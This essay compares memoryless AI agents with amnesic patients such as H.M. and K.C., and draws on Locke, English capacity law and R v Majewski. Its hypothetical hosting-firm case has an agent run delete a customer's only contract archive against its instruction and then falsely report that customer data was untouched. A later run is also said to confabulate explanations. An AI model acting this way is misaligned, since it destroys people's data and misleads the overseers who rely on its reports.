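# Amnesia, dementia and legal responsibility as analogies for memoryless AI agents

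## Memory loss in people, missing memory in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents begin each task with no memory of earlier ones. If such an agent does harm and someone later asks it to explain, the system that answers does not remember the act. Courts, doctors and philosophers have long dealt with people in something like this position. Some defendants cannot remember the crime, some prisoners develop dementia while awaiting punishment, and some patients are cared for under instructions they wrote before they lost the capacity to write new ones. How much we can learn about AI agents from these cases depends on how similar the two are, and judging that requires some knowledge of how memory fails in people and what an agent retains.

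### Kinds of memory and kinds of loss

Psychologists divide long-term memory into systems that can fail separately. Episodic memory is memory of events one lived through. *The sense of diachronic personal identity* (Klein, 2012) gives the example of recalling a meeting with Emily at the office last Monday. Such a memory includes the awareness that the event happened to oneself. Semantic memory holds facts, such as that Sacramento is the capital of California, and people usually don't remember when or where they learned them. It also holds facts about oneself, such as where one was born, which people know without recalling the birth. Procedural memory holds skills, like typing or riding a bicycle, which people demonstrate by doing them and often cannot put into words.

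Retrograde amnesia takes away memories from before an injury or illness, often the most recent ones first. Anterograde amnesia stops new experiences from becoming lasting memories, so a patient may hold a sensible conversation and not remember it ten minutes later. One patient can have both. Dementia is a lasting and usually progressive decline in several mental abilities, and its most common cause is Alzheimer's disease. Early on, a woman with dementia may forget this morning's visitor but remember her wedding. Later she may lose language, judgement and the ability to recognise her children. The difference between amnesia and dementia matters in court because a person with pure amnesia can follow an argument about what they did, while a person with advanced dementia may be unable to follow any argument.

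Klein and his colleagues studied a patient, D.B., whose case shows that one memory system can be lost while another stays intact. D.B. was 79, and his brain had been deprived of oxygen when his heart stopped. He could not recollect anything he had done in any period of his life, even a few minutes before. He had also lost some factual knowledge. He knew the name of his high school but not the year of his birth, and he said that the British discovered America in 1812. The researchers asked him twice to rate how well a list of personality traits described him, and asked the daughter he lived with to rate him on the same list. His two sets of ratings agreed with each other and with hers, so he knew his own character accurately even though he could not recall any of the episodes behind it.

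That is one man and one list of traits, but Klein draws on a large clinical literature with the same pattern, and he concludes that people can lose episodic memory entirely and still feel themselves to be the same continuing person. (The philosopher Carl Craver has made a related case about agency from H.M. and K.C., two people who could form no lasting new memories of the events they lived through, though H.M. could still learn new skills and K.C. some new facts.)

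### What an agent keeps when a run ends

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, most of them built for programming, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that its developer fixes in training. The harness is all the software around it. Suppose the task is to tidy a folder. The harness sends the model the instruction, and the model returns a request to list the folder's contents. The harness lists them, adds the result to the working text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The model returns its next request, and so on until the work is done. A run is one continuous episode of this kind, from the first instruction until the harness discards the working text.

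The model retains nothing even between two steps of the same run. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, describes each request in its documentation as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells programmers to send the full conversation history every time. The model seems to remember earlier steps because the harness sends it the text again. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When the window is nearly full, most harnesses have a model write a summary and continue from that. Barbaste and colleagues found some version of this in seven of their eleven systems. Google's agent, Gemini CLI, begins summarising at half the limit and keeps the latest 30% of the history word for word. A long run can therefore lose details from its beginning, including instructions given there.

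The weights are unchanged when the run ends. They carry general knowledge and skills, so the next run can still write code and tell a customer's file from a temporary one. An agent may also have memory files, which are texts saved outside the model for later runs to read, and a log, which is the stored record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Both are text on a disk, but a log is usually kept for people to read. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another source-code study, notes that some agents save record files that no later run reads. An agent whose later runs receive nothing from its earlier ones is memoryless, however complete its logs are.

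The run's effects also persist, so a deleted file stays deleted. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, points out that agents leave behind patches, intermediate results and tool outputs, which later sessions often re-read. A later run can come across its predecessor's traces much as a stranger might.

A memoryless agent resembles a patient with severe anterograde amnesia but intact semantic and procedural memory. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) calls the condition "session amnesia" and presents its own product as the cure. The comparison is imperfect because D.B. had lived the life he could not recall, and presumably his picture of himself came from it. An agent's weights come from training that ended before the run began, and the run does not change them.

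### Which agents still forget

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, reports that developers usually build, deploy and test agents as systems that reset after each task. This is no longer the norm among commercial programming agents. The table is based on Barbaste and colleagues, who examined versions from July 2026. Its last row covers Ark, a research prototype described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026).

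| Agent | What a new run receives from earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Notes that the model has written about the project, beside instruction files that people write |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Notes that a background process extracts from earlier runs |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Note files that the model edits, plus additions that the user approves |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Two short note files, and a tool for searching past conversations |
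| OpenHands | Facts that the model has added to the project's instruction file |
| OpenClaw | Whatever a helper agent retrieves just before each reply, if the plugin is on |
| Pi, Mini-SWE-Agent | Nothing beyond the stored session itself |
| Ark | Nothing |

A few months earlier, Rombaut had classified OpenHands as an agent without memory, so such classifications can quickly go out of date. They can also depend on a user's settings or location. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, a page of the Codex documentation, the feature is off by default, and at launch it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Some users avoid the reset by continuing the same thread. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends keeping important work in one "durable thread" that retains its history.

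Agents that have memory mostly keep what makes the next job faster. Pedada and Dhavala (2026), in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, propose a design that keeps task specifications, data formats, tool settings and output rules, and deliberately discards the session's reasoning. They tested it by giving a formatting rule once and then withholding it. Agents without memory completed none of 12 trials, agents with the selective memory completed all 12, and agents that received the whole conversation completed 8 while reading about twice as much text. With so few trials, the gap between 12 and 8 could be chance. The design is sensible engineering, but an investigator would want the discarded reasoning.

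The wider literature shows a similar tendency. Of the works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 88 with auditing how an agent used it, but only 27 offer a way to undo the effects of a bad record. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent with lasting memory should be able to record what it knew, when it knew it and why it acted. They find that current systems often fail to do this, so an agent may well remember a user's preferred indentation but have no record of destroying the user's data.

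### Monday and Tuesday

A small web-hosting firm uses a memoryless agent for housekeeping. On Monday morning the office manager tells it to free ten gigabytes on the server without deleting anything that belongs to a customer. The Monday run finds only four gigabytes of old backups. It deletes an archive labelled "hartley-2019", which holds a customer's only copy of her contracts, and reports that it has freed the space and left all customer data alone. The run ends. On Tuesday Mrs Hartley calls, and the manager starts a new run of the same model and asks why it deleted the Hartley archive.

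He first asks without providing the log. The Tuesday run's context window contains nothing about Monday except the question's claim that there was a Hartley archive and that "you" deleted it. The model will answer anyway. It may deny the deletion, or it may apologise and explain that it mistook the archive for a duplicate, which is a common reason for such accidents but isn't based on what happened on Monday. Some patients with memory loss similarly fill gaps with stories they sincerely believe, which neurologists call confabulation. The accurate answer would be that the run has no record of the event and would need to see the log.

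Then the manager pastes in the log, which shows the instruction, the listing, the shortfall of six gigabytes, the delete command and the final message. The Tuesday run can now describe what happened and point out that Monday's report was false, but so could any competent reader, including a model from a rival company. The log's only evidence of the Monday run's reasons is what that run wrote along the way, perhaps a line like "old archive, probably unused". Whether such text gives the real cause of an act is an open research question, even within a single run.

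The harness can also load Monday's entire text as the conversation so far, instead of presenting it as a document to read, as the manager did. The model was already working from re-sent text on Monday, so the new request follows Monday's last step just as that step followed the one before. (This is an inference from how the interfaces work; the companies' documentation does not put it this way.) It would be fairer to describe this as resuming the Monday run than as starting a Tuesday run with a good briefing. Resuming a run in this way has no human counterpart, since a person who reads his old diary does not resume the earlier day.

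In practice the restoration is often incomplete. The harness may have replaced the early steps with a summary. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, longer if the developer attaches them to a saved conversation, and not at all if the developer turns storage off. The form of the text also doesn't prove where it came from. According to Anthropic's documentation, the earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from Claude, so a forged record of Monday would load just as the real one would.

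To prevent a repeat, the manager could switch to an agent that reads memory files and write "never delete anything under /customers" in one, so that every later run starts with that line. But Anthropic describes Claude Code's instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and advises anyone who must stop an action to use a hook, a small program that runs before the action and can block it. The line must also be in the model's context window when the agent acts. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish stored information from active information, which is present in a form that can affect the next output. An agent can recite a rule when asked and act at another time without that rule in its context window.

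### Locke's answer, and two objections

Should an agent's Tuesday run be held to account for what its Monday run did? John Locke made the classic argument that memory settles such questions. In a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he distinguished the man, a living human body, from the person, and held that a person's identity reaches as far back as consciousness can reach to past actions and thoughts. Klein notes that scholars dispute exactly what Locke meant, but that most take him to mean remembering what one did, or episodic memory. Locke called "person" a "forensic" term, meaning a legal one, for identifying whom one may justly reward or punish for an act.

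Locke argued that if Socrates awake and Socrates asleep shared no consciousness, they would be two persons. Punishing the waking one for the sleeping one's thoughts would be like punishing a man for what his twin did because the two look alike. Two runs of one model are like the twins, since they have the same weights but don't share experience (if experience is the right word). On Locke's view, the manager on Tuesday is wrongly scolding one run for what another did.

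The drunkard was a harder case for Locke, because English courts did punish a man for what he did when drunk and could not afterwards remember. Locke replied that human judges punish justly on the evidence they have, since witnesses can prove the act against the man and nobody can prove for him that he was not conscious of it. He did not argue that the drunk man and the sober man are the same person, and he thought that on Judgement Day, when all secrets are open, no one would have to answer for what he knew nothing of. His friend William Molyneux thought there was a simpler reason to punish the drunkard, which is that getting drunk was his own fault. Locke's reason does not cover the Tuesday run, because anyone with access to the system can check what text went into its context window, and so can prove the lack of memory that Locke thought unprovable.

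Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that the account is circular. For an apparent recollection to count as my memory of stealing the apples, I must already be the one who stole them; otherwise it is a mistake. Memory therefore presupposes personal identity and cannot be what identity consists in. Klein thinks patients weaken this objection. After a head injury, one of them, R.B., had recollections that were plainly about him but did not feel like his own, which suggests that remembering and the sense of self happen to go together but don't have to. The case shows something about how remembering feels, but it does not obviously explain what makes a memory true of one man and false of another, which was Butler's point. The forged log raises the same problem, since a text can contain the sentence "I deleted the archive", but whose act it records depends on timestamps and account records outside the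 text.

In 1785, Thomas Reid objected to Locke's rule with the example of a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he remembers the flogging and captures an enemy's standard, and as an old general he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's rule the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the same rule also implies that he is not, because he doesn't remember the flogging. The usual repair counts people as the same when a chain of overlapping memories connects them, even if no single memory spans the whole chain. Agents that pass summaries from run to run are constantly in the general's position. The Tuesday run may read a note about Monday, and the Wednesday run may read only Tuesday's note, which no longer mentions the archive.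 Under the repaired rule, the Wednesday run is still responsible for what the Monday run did. The repaired rule cannot make this connection for a memoryless agent or a patient like D.B., because neither has a chain of overlapping memories.

### Why the law did not follow him

Criminal courts never made memory a condition of guilt. One reason, which Locke gave, is that forgetting is easy to claim and hard to disprove. Excusing people who forget would also reward those who drank or waited until they forgot. The more fundamental reason is that guilt concerns the offender's mind at the time of the act. If a man plans and commits a murder with a clear mind, then loses all memory of it in a car crash, the crash doesn't change what he intended. Courts also identify the accused as a living human being, by face, fingerprints and documents, without needing a theory of persons. Locke took the law's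 leniency to the insane as a sign that it counts the mad man and the sober man as two persons. Modern courts would say there was one man, whom they excuse because of his condition when he acted.

A later loss of memory can still matter, because courts ask different questions at different times. A defendant's responsibility depends on his state of mind when he acted. Whether the state can try him depends on his present ability to understand the proceedings and help with his defence, which American lawyers call competence to stand trial and English lawyers call fitness to plead. He can therefore be fully responsible for an act but unfit to be tried for it. If his mind fails after he is convicted, a further question is whether the state may still carry out the sentence. Outside the criminal courts, doctors and families ask whether instructions that a person gave in an advance directive while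 competent should bind the person he has since become.

The same separation helps with the hosting firm, though applying it to software is an inference that the legal sources do not make. The first question concerns the Monday run: what instruction was in its window, and what it did despite that instruction. The second question, whether anything can usefully answer for the deletion, concerns the Tuesday run and depends mostly on whether that run has the log. A sanction is harder to place, because the Monday run is over and a reprimand to the Tuesday run is lost when its text is gone, unless somebody writes it into a file or changes the model's weights. The line about the customers' folder is the closest thing the firm has to an advance directive, though it was written by the manager rather than by the agents it is meant to bind, which have not yet started.

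## H.M. and K.C.: people who could form no new memories

Most defendants who claim amnesia say that they lost their memories after the crime. A memoryless agent already lacks them when it acts. The Monday run, for example, could not recall any earlier job when it deleted the Hartley archive. The nearest human cases are people with lasting amnesia, who have to decide what to do without remembering what they did an hour ago. Psychologists and philosophers have studied whether such people are responsible agents at all mostly through two men, H.M. and K.C.

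Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, had severe epilepsy. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed the inner parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories of events. The operation relieved the seizures, but afterwards H.M. could hold information for only a few minutes and could form no long-term memories of what happened to him, according to *Memory, modelling and Marr*, a commentary on an early theory of the hippocampus. He could still learn new skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he watched his hand in a mirror, which most people find awkward at first. Over three days he became good at it, though he didn't remember trying it before.

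Kent Cochrane, or K.C., was a Toronto man who suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) describes his loss of episodic memory as one of the most severe on record. He could not recall a single event from his life, before or after the accident. He still knew facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself, such as when he was born, that he had finished high school and that his brother was dead. He could learn new facts only with difficulty.

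K.C. could not picture his future either. Endel Tulving, the psychologist who introduced the term episodic memory, asked him what he would be doing the next day. K.C. was silent for fifteen seconds and then said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "blank" and compared it to being told to find a chair in an empty room.

According to the review *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations*, researchers initially thought that H.M. and patients like him had normal intellect, language and short-term memory. Later work has found subtler effects of hippocampal damage on perception and working memory, and K.C.'s injuries extended beyond the hippocampus. So neither man is a pure case of episodic memory loss, but they are about as close to one as real patients come.

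### Craver's argument

Many writers hold that a being without episodic memory cannot be a self, a person or an agent in the full sense. They usually argue, roughly, that to act as a person does, someone must see their present choice as part of a life, looking back on what they have done and forward to what they will have to live with, and that someone who can do neither has only the present moment. Locke's view of personal identity is related to this idea.

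In 2012 Craver pointed out that patients can put such claims to the test. If episodic memory is necessary for being an agent, then nobody without it is an agent, so a single patient who lacks the memory but has the capacity refutes the claim. It doesn't matter how rare the patient is, or how much everyone else relies on memory when they make decisions. (This is why the literature can take one man from Toronto so seriously. In most of psychology a sample of one would be an embarrassment.)

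Some of Craver's evidence concerns character. H.M. was recognisably the same man to the people who tested him over several decades, though he met them as strangers each time. K.C.'s character changed with his accident. He had been a daredevil who worked for rock bands, drank and took risks on motorcycles, but he became calm and quiet and stayed that way. When Tulving asked him to rate his own personality, he described the quiet man he had become. This goes further than the case of D.B., who knew his own character but could have learned it before his memory failed. K.C. must have learned about his new character after the accident, though he couldn't recall any occasion when he had shown it.

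Craver's other evidence concerns conduct. One amnesic patient, Mr B, fled the room where he had undergone a procedure he could not recall. This alone doesn't prove much about agency, since a dog will also avoid the vet. But it does show that an experience can affect a patient's later choices even if he has no memory of it.

A defender of the necessity claim could reply that "agent" may just mean someone who can recollect his past and imagine his future, in which case K.C. isn't one by definition. The claim is then true, but it leaves open whether K.C. can make a promise, weigh a risk or know that he has done wrong. Craver and colleagues later called this kind of shift in meaning "semantic drift", when they found it in the claim that amnesic patients lack "temporal consciousness". Writers define the term narrowly, as remembering and imagining events, show that the patients can't do this, and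 then conclude that the patients have no grasp of time.

A better reply is that H.M. and K.C. each had normal memory for almost thirty years and became agents during that time. Their cases cannot rule out that a person needs episodic memory to become an agent, even if they can remain one without it. H.C., another patient whom Craver's collaborators tested, is more useful here because her amnesia dates from early childhood. She makes choices about the future much as other people do. This is evidence from one young woman and one kind of choice, but it counts against the idea that nobody can learn to care about the future without normal episodic memory.

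Some philosophers also hold that being a self requires being able to tell a story of one's life. In 2012, Craver left open whether amnesic patients could do this. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* (2017) answers part of the question, as its title suggests. It separates two reasons why a patient's story might be poor, that he has few details to put in it or that he cannot join them together. If he can join them, his thin stories reflect a shortage of details.

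### Time, money and regret

Craver and colleagues tested whether K.C. was "stuck in time", as people often said. In an interview, he said that the past consists of events that have already happened, that nobody can change them, and that people can change the future "by doing different things". Asked whether a murderer could later undo the murder, he said no. The researchers also had him place 15 events from his own life, between 1960 and 1981, on a timeline. He put 10 in the right order. Four of the other five were events he knew nothing about, including three accidents in which he had lost consciousness. But he placed events closer together and closer to the present than they really were, and he usually believed he was about ten years younger than he was.

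They also tested K.C.'s choices, because a man can talk sensibly about time without caring about it. People usually value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, which psychologists call temporal discounting. A common formula is V = A / (1 + kD), where A is the amount, D the delay, V the reward's present value to the person, and k a measure of impatience. If k is 1 per year, $100 in a year is worth $50 today. A man who lived only in the present would have a very high k and take almost any sum now, while a man to whom delays meant nothing would have a k of zero and always choose the larger sum. K.C. was between these extremes, and with rewards of $100 and $2,000 and delays of up to ten years, his curves fell within the range of 18 healthy people. He also scored in the lowest percentile on a questionnaire about living for the pleasures of the present. Three other amnesic patients, D.G.,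 D.A. and H.C., gave similar results.

The test could only have detected a large difference between K.C. and the 18 controls, so it can't establish that amnesia has no effect on patience. But it does answer the claim at issue, that a person like K.C. could not value the future at all, because he plainly did. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* reports a later experiment that did find a difference. Healthy people became more patient when the experimenters prompted them to imagine spending the future reward, and amnesic patients did not. The patients seem to know that a larger sum later is worth having without being able to picture having it.

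Regret is harder to assess. K.C. could explain what it is and said that a regretful person would "try to make it right", but he could name no regret of his own, nor any that his mother or Richard Nixon might have. Craver and colleagues also looked for regret in his choices, using a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In its standard form, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble that gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. Then they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most take the chance of $5 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so a consistent person would choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. One explanation for the inconsistency is that people fear they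 would regret giving up a sure million if they got nothing. K.C. was as inconsistent as the controls, but this is weak evidence that he anticipated regret, because people may instead overvalue certainty.

Craver goes further in the summary of a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, where he reports evidence of pride, shame and regret in people with episodic amnesia. That would matter for responsibility, because we usually want a wrongdoer to feel something about what he did as well as to understand that it was wrong. For example, K.C. might be ashamed of something his mother told him he had done, relying on her word much as the Tuesday run relies on the log.

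Amnesic patients do have trouble learning from consequences. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money overall. Healthy players come to prefer the good decks. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review, reports that patients with hippocampal damage never did, even when they drew the cards without a pause. They failed to settle on any deck, rather than chasing the big wins. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour in a person with episodic amnesia*, likewise found no recklessness in the one patient they tested. So a patient may weigh a risk properly if somebody explains it to him, but be bad at discovering it for himself. However, *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, cites studies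 in which such patients learned the emotional value of experiences and made decisions accordingly, which fits what Mr B did. The paper treats this as the reason they can form and keep relationships.

### Moral judgement

In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to five men whose hippocampus had shrunk on both sides after brain inflammation, and to 11 healthy men of similar age and intelligence. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as choosing which way to steer a turnip harvester. The 13 hardest involved harming one person to save others. In one, a submarine is trapped under ice without enough oxygen for everyone, a crewman is dying of his wounds, and the captain can save the rest only by shooting him. Each man read each scenario at his own pace and then had 25 seconds to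 say whether he would take the proposed action.

The patients approved of such acts significantly less often than the controls. Philosophers call it utilitarian to kill one person to save more, and deontological to refuse to do harm whatever the benefit. The patients sweated more as they decided and said they had gone by emotional instinct. The controls said they had also pictured the consequences and thought about the good that would come of the act. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients could not picture the consequences well enough for this to outweigh their revulsion at killing. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, approve of the killing more often than healthy people do.

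Craver and Keven (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, obtained a different result. They put moral dilemmas to people who could neither remember past events nor imagine future ones, and report that vividly imagining a scene swayed their answers as it does other people's. The patients in the two studies differed. McCormick's five still gave about two thirds as many details of remembered events as healthy people (33 against 51 on a standard interview), whereas K.C. could give none. With groups this small, one or two unusual men could also produce or hide a difference.

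The disagreement matters less for responsibility than it might seem. Many philosophers would defend refusing to shoot the crewman. Even if amnesia pushes people towards that answer, they are still making moral judgements, and neither experiment suggests that they can't tell a harmful act from a harmless one.

### Feelings that outlast their cause

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied patients with severe amnesia after damage to the hippocampus on both sides. There were five of them, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. The patients watched sad film clips, including a funeral, on one day and funny ones on another. The researchers asked about their mood before the clips, straight afterwards, and again 20 to 30 minutes later (Scientific American,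 *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*). A memory test five to ten minutes after the clips ended showed that the patients remembered little or nothing of them, but the sadness or happiness was still there at the last mood check.

A later experiment with Alzheimer's patients had a similar outcome. Discover's *The memory fades the emotion remains* reports that four of them could recall no detail of the sad films, but all four still felt sad after the memory test, and three felt sad half an hour later. The groups were small and reported their own moods, and half an hour is a short time. Still, a nurse who insults a patient cannot excuse herself by saying he will forget it in ten minutes, because he may go on feeling bad without knowing why, which could well be worse.

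### Consent without lasting memory

These experiments required the agreement of the patients or someone acting for them. Craver and Rosenbaum (2018), in *Consent without memory*, ask whether a person with episodic amnesia can consent to a scientific experiment. They use these patients to examine what episodic memory contributes to consent in general, because some have lost almost all of it but still have normal intelligence, factual recall and working memory. McCormick and colleagues took the cautious approach of getting written consent from each of the five patients and involving close relatives in the process.

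In England and Wales the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs such cases. Under section 3 a person can make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate their decision. Section 3(3) says that being able to retain the information for only a short period does not by itself mean that a person can't decide, so H.M.'s amnesia would not by itself have prevented him from making every decision under this test. The person has to retain the information for long enough to make the decision, and the official code of practice suggests notebooks, photographs and recordings as aids.

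How long a person must retain information depends on the decision. A nurse could explain a flu jab to K.C., answer his questions and hear his answer in five minutes, and he might well have capacity for that decision even if he forgot the whole conversation within hours. Selling his house would be different, because it takes months and each meeting depends on the one before. Research often falls between the two. A patient may validly agree to a brain scan on the spot, but his right to withdraw from the study is of little use if he doesn't know he is in one. The obvious remedy is to explain the study and ask for his consent again at every visit.

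### One run of an agent

The clinical papers do not discuss software, so applying them to an agent is an inference. K.C. could act for reasons without remembering his past, so an agent's lack of such memories doesn't by itself show that it can't. The manager of the hosting firm therefore couldn't use that lack alone to argue that there is no point in asking why the Monday run deleted the archive. On Monday the run had its instruction, the list of folders and the figure of ten gigabytes in its context window, and it compared them and chose a command. If it wasn't acting for a reason, that must be because of something other than its lack of earlier memories.

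Within the run, the agent was actually better placed than H.M. He lost the thread after a few minutes, while a run can keep its instruction and everything it has read since in view for hours, provided the harness doesn't replace the early text with a summary. By the standard of section 3(3) the Monday run had no problem with retention, since the words about customers' data were in front of it when it issued the delete command. A run that deleted the archive after a summary had dropped those words would be a different case, more like a patient who signs a contract having forgotten its main condition. (The Act protects a person's right to decide for himself, and nobody is claiming such a right for the agent. The point that carries over is that retention need only last as long as the decision.)

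The model's character also persists, because it is in the weights. Its usual habits, such as checking a folder twice or being overconfident, will be there in the next run. This resembles the steadiness of K.C.'s temperament, but it is less secure, because a few lines of instructions can make a model careful or reckless for the length of a run, whereas a note could not have made K.C. a daredevil again.

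Craver's argument isn't enough to show that the AI agent is responsible, however. K.C. works as a counterexample because we have plenty of evidence, apart from his memory, that he is an agent: he is a human being, he had a job and friends, he answers questions about regret, and he waits for larger rewards. But people disagree about whether a language model understands instructions or cares about anything in the way that responsibility requires. The cases of H.M. and K.C. therefore answer the objection that a run can't be an agent because it forms no lasting memories, but they don't answer the other objections.

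The comparison fails after the run ends. H.M. got better at tracing the star, and Mr B kept out of the room. But an agent that tidies the firm's server every Monday for a year will be no better at it in December than in January, and a run that has just lost a customer's contracts does not make the next run more careful with old archives. If the manager shouts at H.M., H.M. may feel upset for half an hour without knowing why, but if he shouts at the Tuesday run, not even that effect carries over to the next one. A developer could use Monday's log to train a later model, and the result might look something like a habit. But someone other than the agent would have decided on it, and it would appear in every run of the new model, including those working for firms that have never lost an archive.

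Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, compares agents directly with amnesic patients. His example is Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who could form no new memories but kept his skills, his response to music and his relationships. Menon argues that human identity rests on several systems that can cover for one another, while an agent's rests on stored text alone, so an agent that loses its text loses everything. His claim that agents have nothing equivalent to procedural memory seems too strong, since the model's weights hold skills, although a run cannot add to those skills by practising them.

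Menon proposes separate text files for different purposes, including one for procedures that have worked before, and presents his own open-source program as a start. Such a file could help the hosting firm. But a run has to read the file and apply it, so the file is more like a reminder taped to H.M.'s desk than like the manual skill he learned. Menon also concedes a difference that the files would not remove. Jimmie was always someone, even between the moments he lost, whereas an agent starts afresh at each call, with no continuous experiencer between calls.

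### Does a model have a moral history?

In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue that a language model's lack of memory between sessions is an obstacle to treating it as a stable subject of responsibility. They discuss people who take personal advice from chatbots. If a human counsellor keeps giving the same harmful advice, we can hold him to account and expect him to change. A language model, they say, has no "moral history" of this kind. In its next session it does not remember the bad advice and has no commitment to correcting it. We can find patterns in its behaviour only as statistics over many calls, and they call the claim that it has promised not to do it again "technically empty".

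The point about remembering is too strong as it stands. If K.C. had given a friend terrible advice on Monday, he would not have remembered it on Tuesday or felt any need to correct it, but he would still have given it. His friends could have told him about it, blamed him if he had known better at the time, and counted it against him when he next offered advice. A person's moral history includes what he did as well as what he remembers doing, and other people can keep a record of it.

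The point about statistics is also weaker than it looks, because we judge people by patterns over many cases too. We learn that a counsellor is careless by noticing that he was careless with one client after another. Models are easier to study in this way than H.M. was, because an engineer can run a model a thousand times from the same starting point. If she gives every run the same folder and the same instruction, and three hundred of them delete the archive, she has learned something definite about the model, and she could have learned it before the firm bought it.

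The argument is still partly right, but it depends on two facts together. The Tuesday run doesn't remember Monday's deletion, and the deletion changed nothing else in the system. A person who forgets usually meets only the first condition, because the forgotten experience has left some habit, mood or aversion behind. With a memoryless agent, we can say that runs of this model tend to delete old archives, but not that it should have learned after the first time, because nothing in it could have learned.

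This also supports what Bertina and Shakeri say about promises. When the Tuesday run writes that it will be more careful in future, it cannot bind the run that starts on Wednesday. A promise K.C. made on his own would not bind him later either, but he might write it in a diary, and his mother could hold him to it. The agent depends on a person at the firm to record its promises and hold it to them, unless the firm has chosen an agent that writes its own notes.

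Bertina and Shakeri make their claim more useful by adding that the model's behaviour does have a history, which consists of its training data, its safety training and the decisions of the companies that deploy it, and that institutions control this history. They think it is hard to trace, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. That may be so for a chatbot that millions of lonely people consult, and they describe their account as a theoretical model that still needs testing. Responsibility seems easier to trace at the hosting firm, where the manager gave the instruction, nobody set up a block on customers' folders, and the log records the rest. If another customer's archive disappears in June, the run that deletes it will never have deleted one before, but the manager will have had a warning.

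## Robert Majewski: forgetting that the offender brought about

Neither H.M. nor K.C. meant to lose his memory. Many people who cannot remember committing a crime have themselves to blame, because they were drunk at the time. Locke's friend Molyneux thought this was reason enough to punish them. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, decided the case of Robert Majewski on much the same ground.

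According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Majewski* (1975), a fight broke out in The Bull, a pub in Basildon, on the evening of 19 February 1973. The landlord tried to throw another man out, and Majewski stepped in to stop him. When the landlord went to telephone the police, Majewski head-butted him. Majewski and the other man ended up outside and fought their way back in, and in the struggle Majewski cut the landlord's hand with a piece of glass. He kicked the officer who arrested him, kicked and injured another on the way to the police station, and the next morning attacked an inspector who came to his cell.

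At his trial Majewski said he had been taking a mixture of drugs for some time and had drunk a fair amount that evening. Apart from a moment of struggling with the police, he remembered nothing until he woke at the station in handcuffs. A doctor testified for him that drink on top of these drugs would cause rapid intoxication and aggressive, paranoid behaviour, followed by memory loss. The judge told the jury they could ignore the drink and drugs as a defence. They convicted him on six counts of assault, and he received three years' probation. His appeals failed, the last before seven judges of the House of Lords, in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Majewski* (1976).

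### Basic and specific intent

For most serious crimes, an English prosecutor must prove a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. Usually this means the defendant intended the harm or knew he might cause it. A man who was too drunk to know he was hitting anybody has no guilty mind in this sense, and on ordinary principles the jury would have to acquit him. The Lords thought this would leave the public unprotected, so they confirmed a rule that divides crimes into two kinds.

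Murder, theft and wounding with intent to cause grievous bodily harm are crimes of specific intent, so the jury may take a defendant's drunkenness into account when deciding whether he had the intent. Assault, manslaughter, rape and unlawful wounding are crimes of basic intent, for which a defendant who got drunk voluntarily can't use his drunkenness to show that he lacked a guilty mind. Lord Elwyn-Jones, the Lord Chancellor, reasoned that taking the drink and drugs was itself "a reckless course of conduct", and that recklessness is enough for assault.

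The charge therefore determines which rule applies to the same act. If a drunk man slashes a landlord's hand and is charged with wounding with intent, the jury may conclude that he was too drunk to form that intent. If he is charged with unlawful wounding instead, the jury must decide what he realised at the time while disregarding the evidence that he was drunk.

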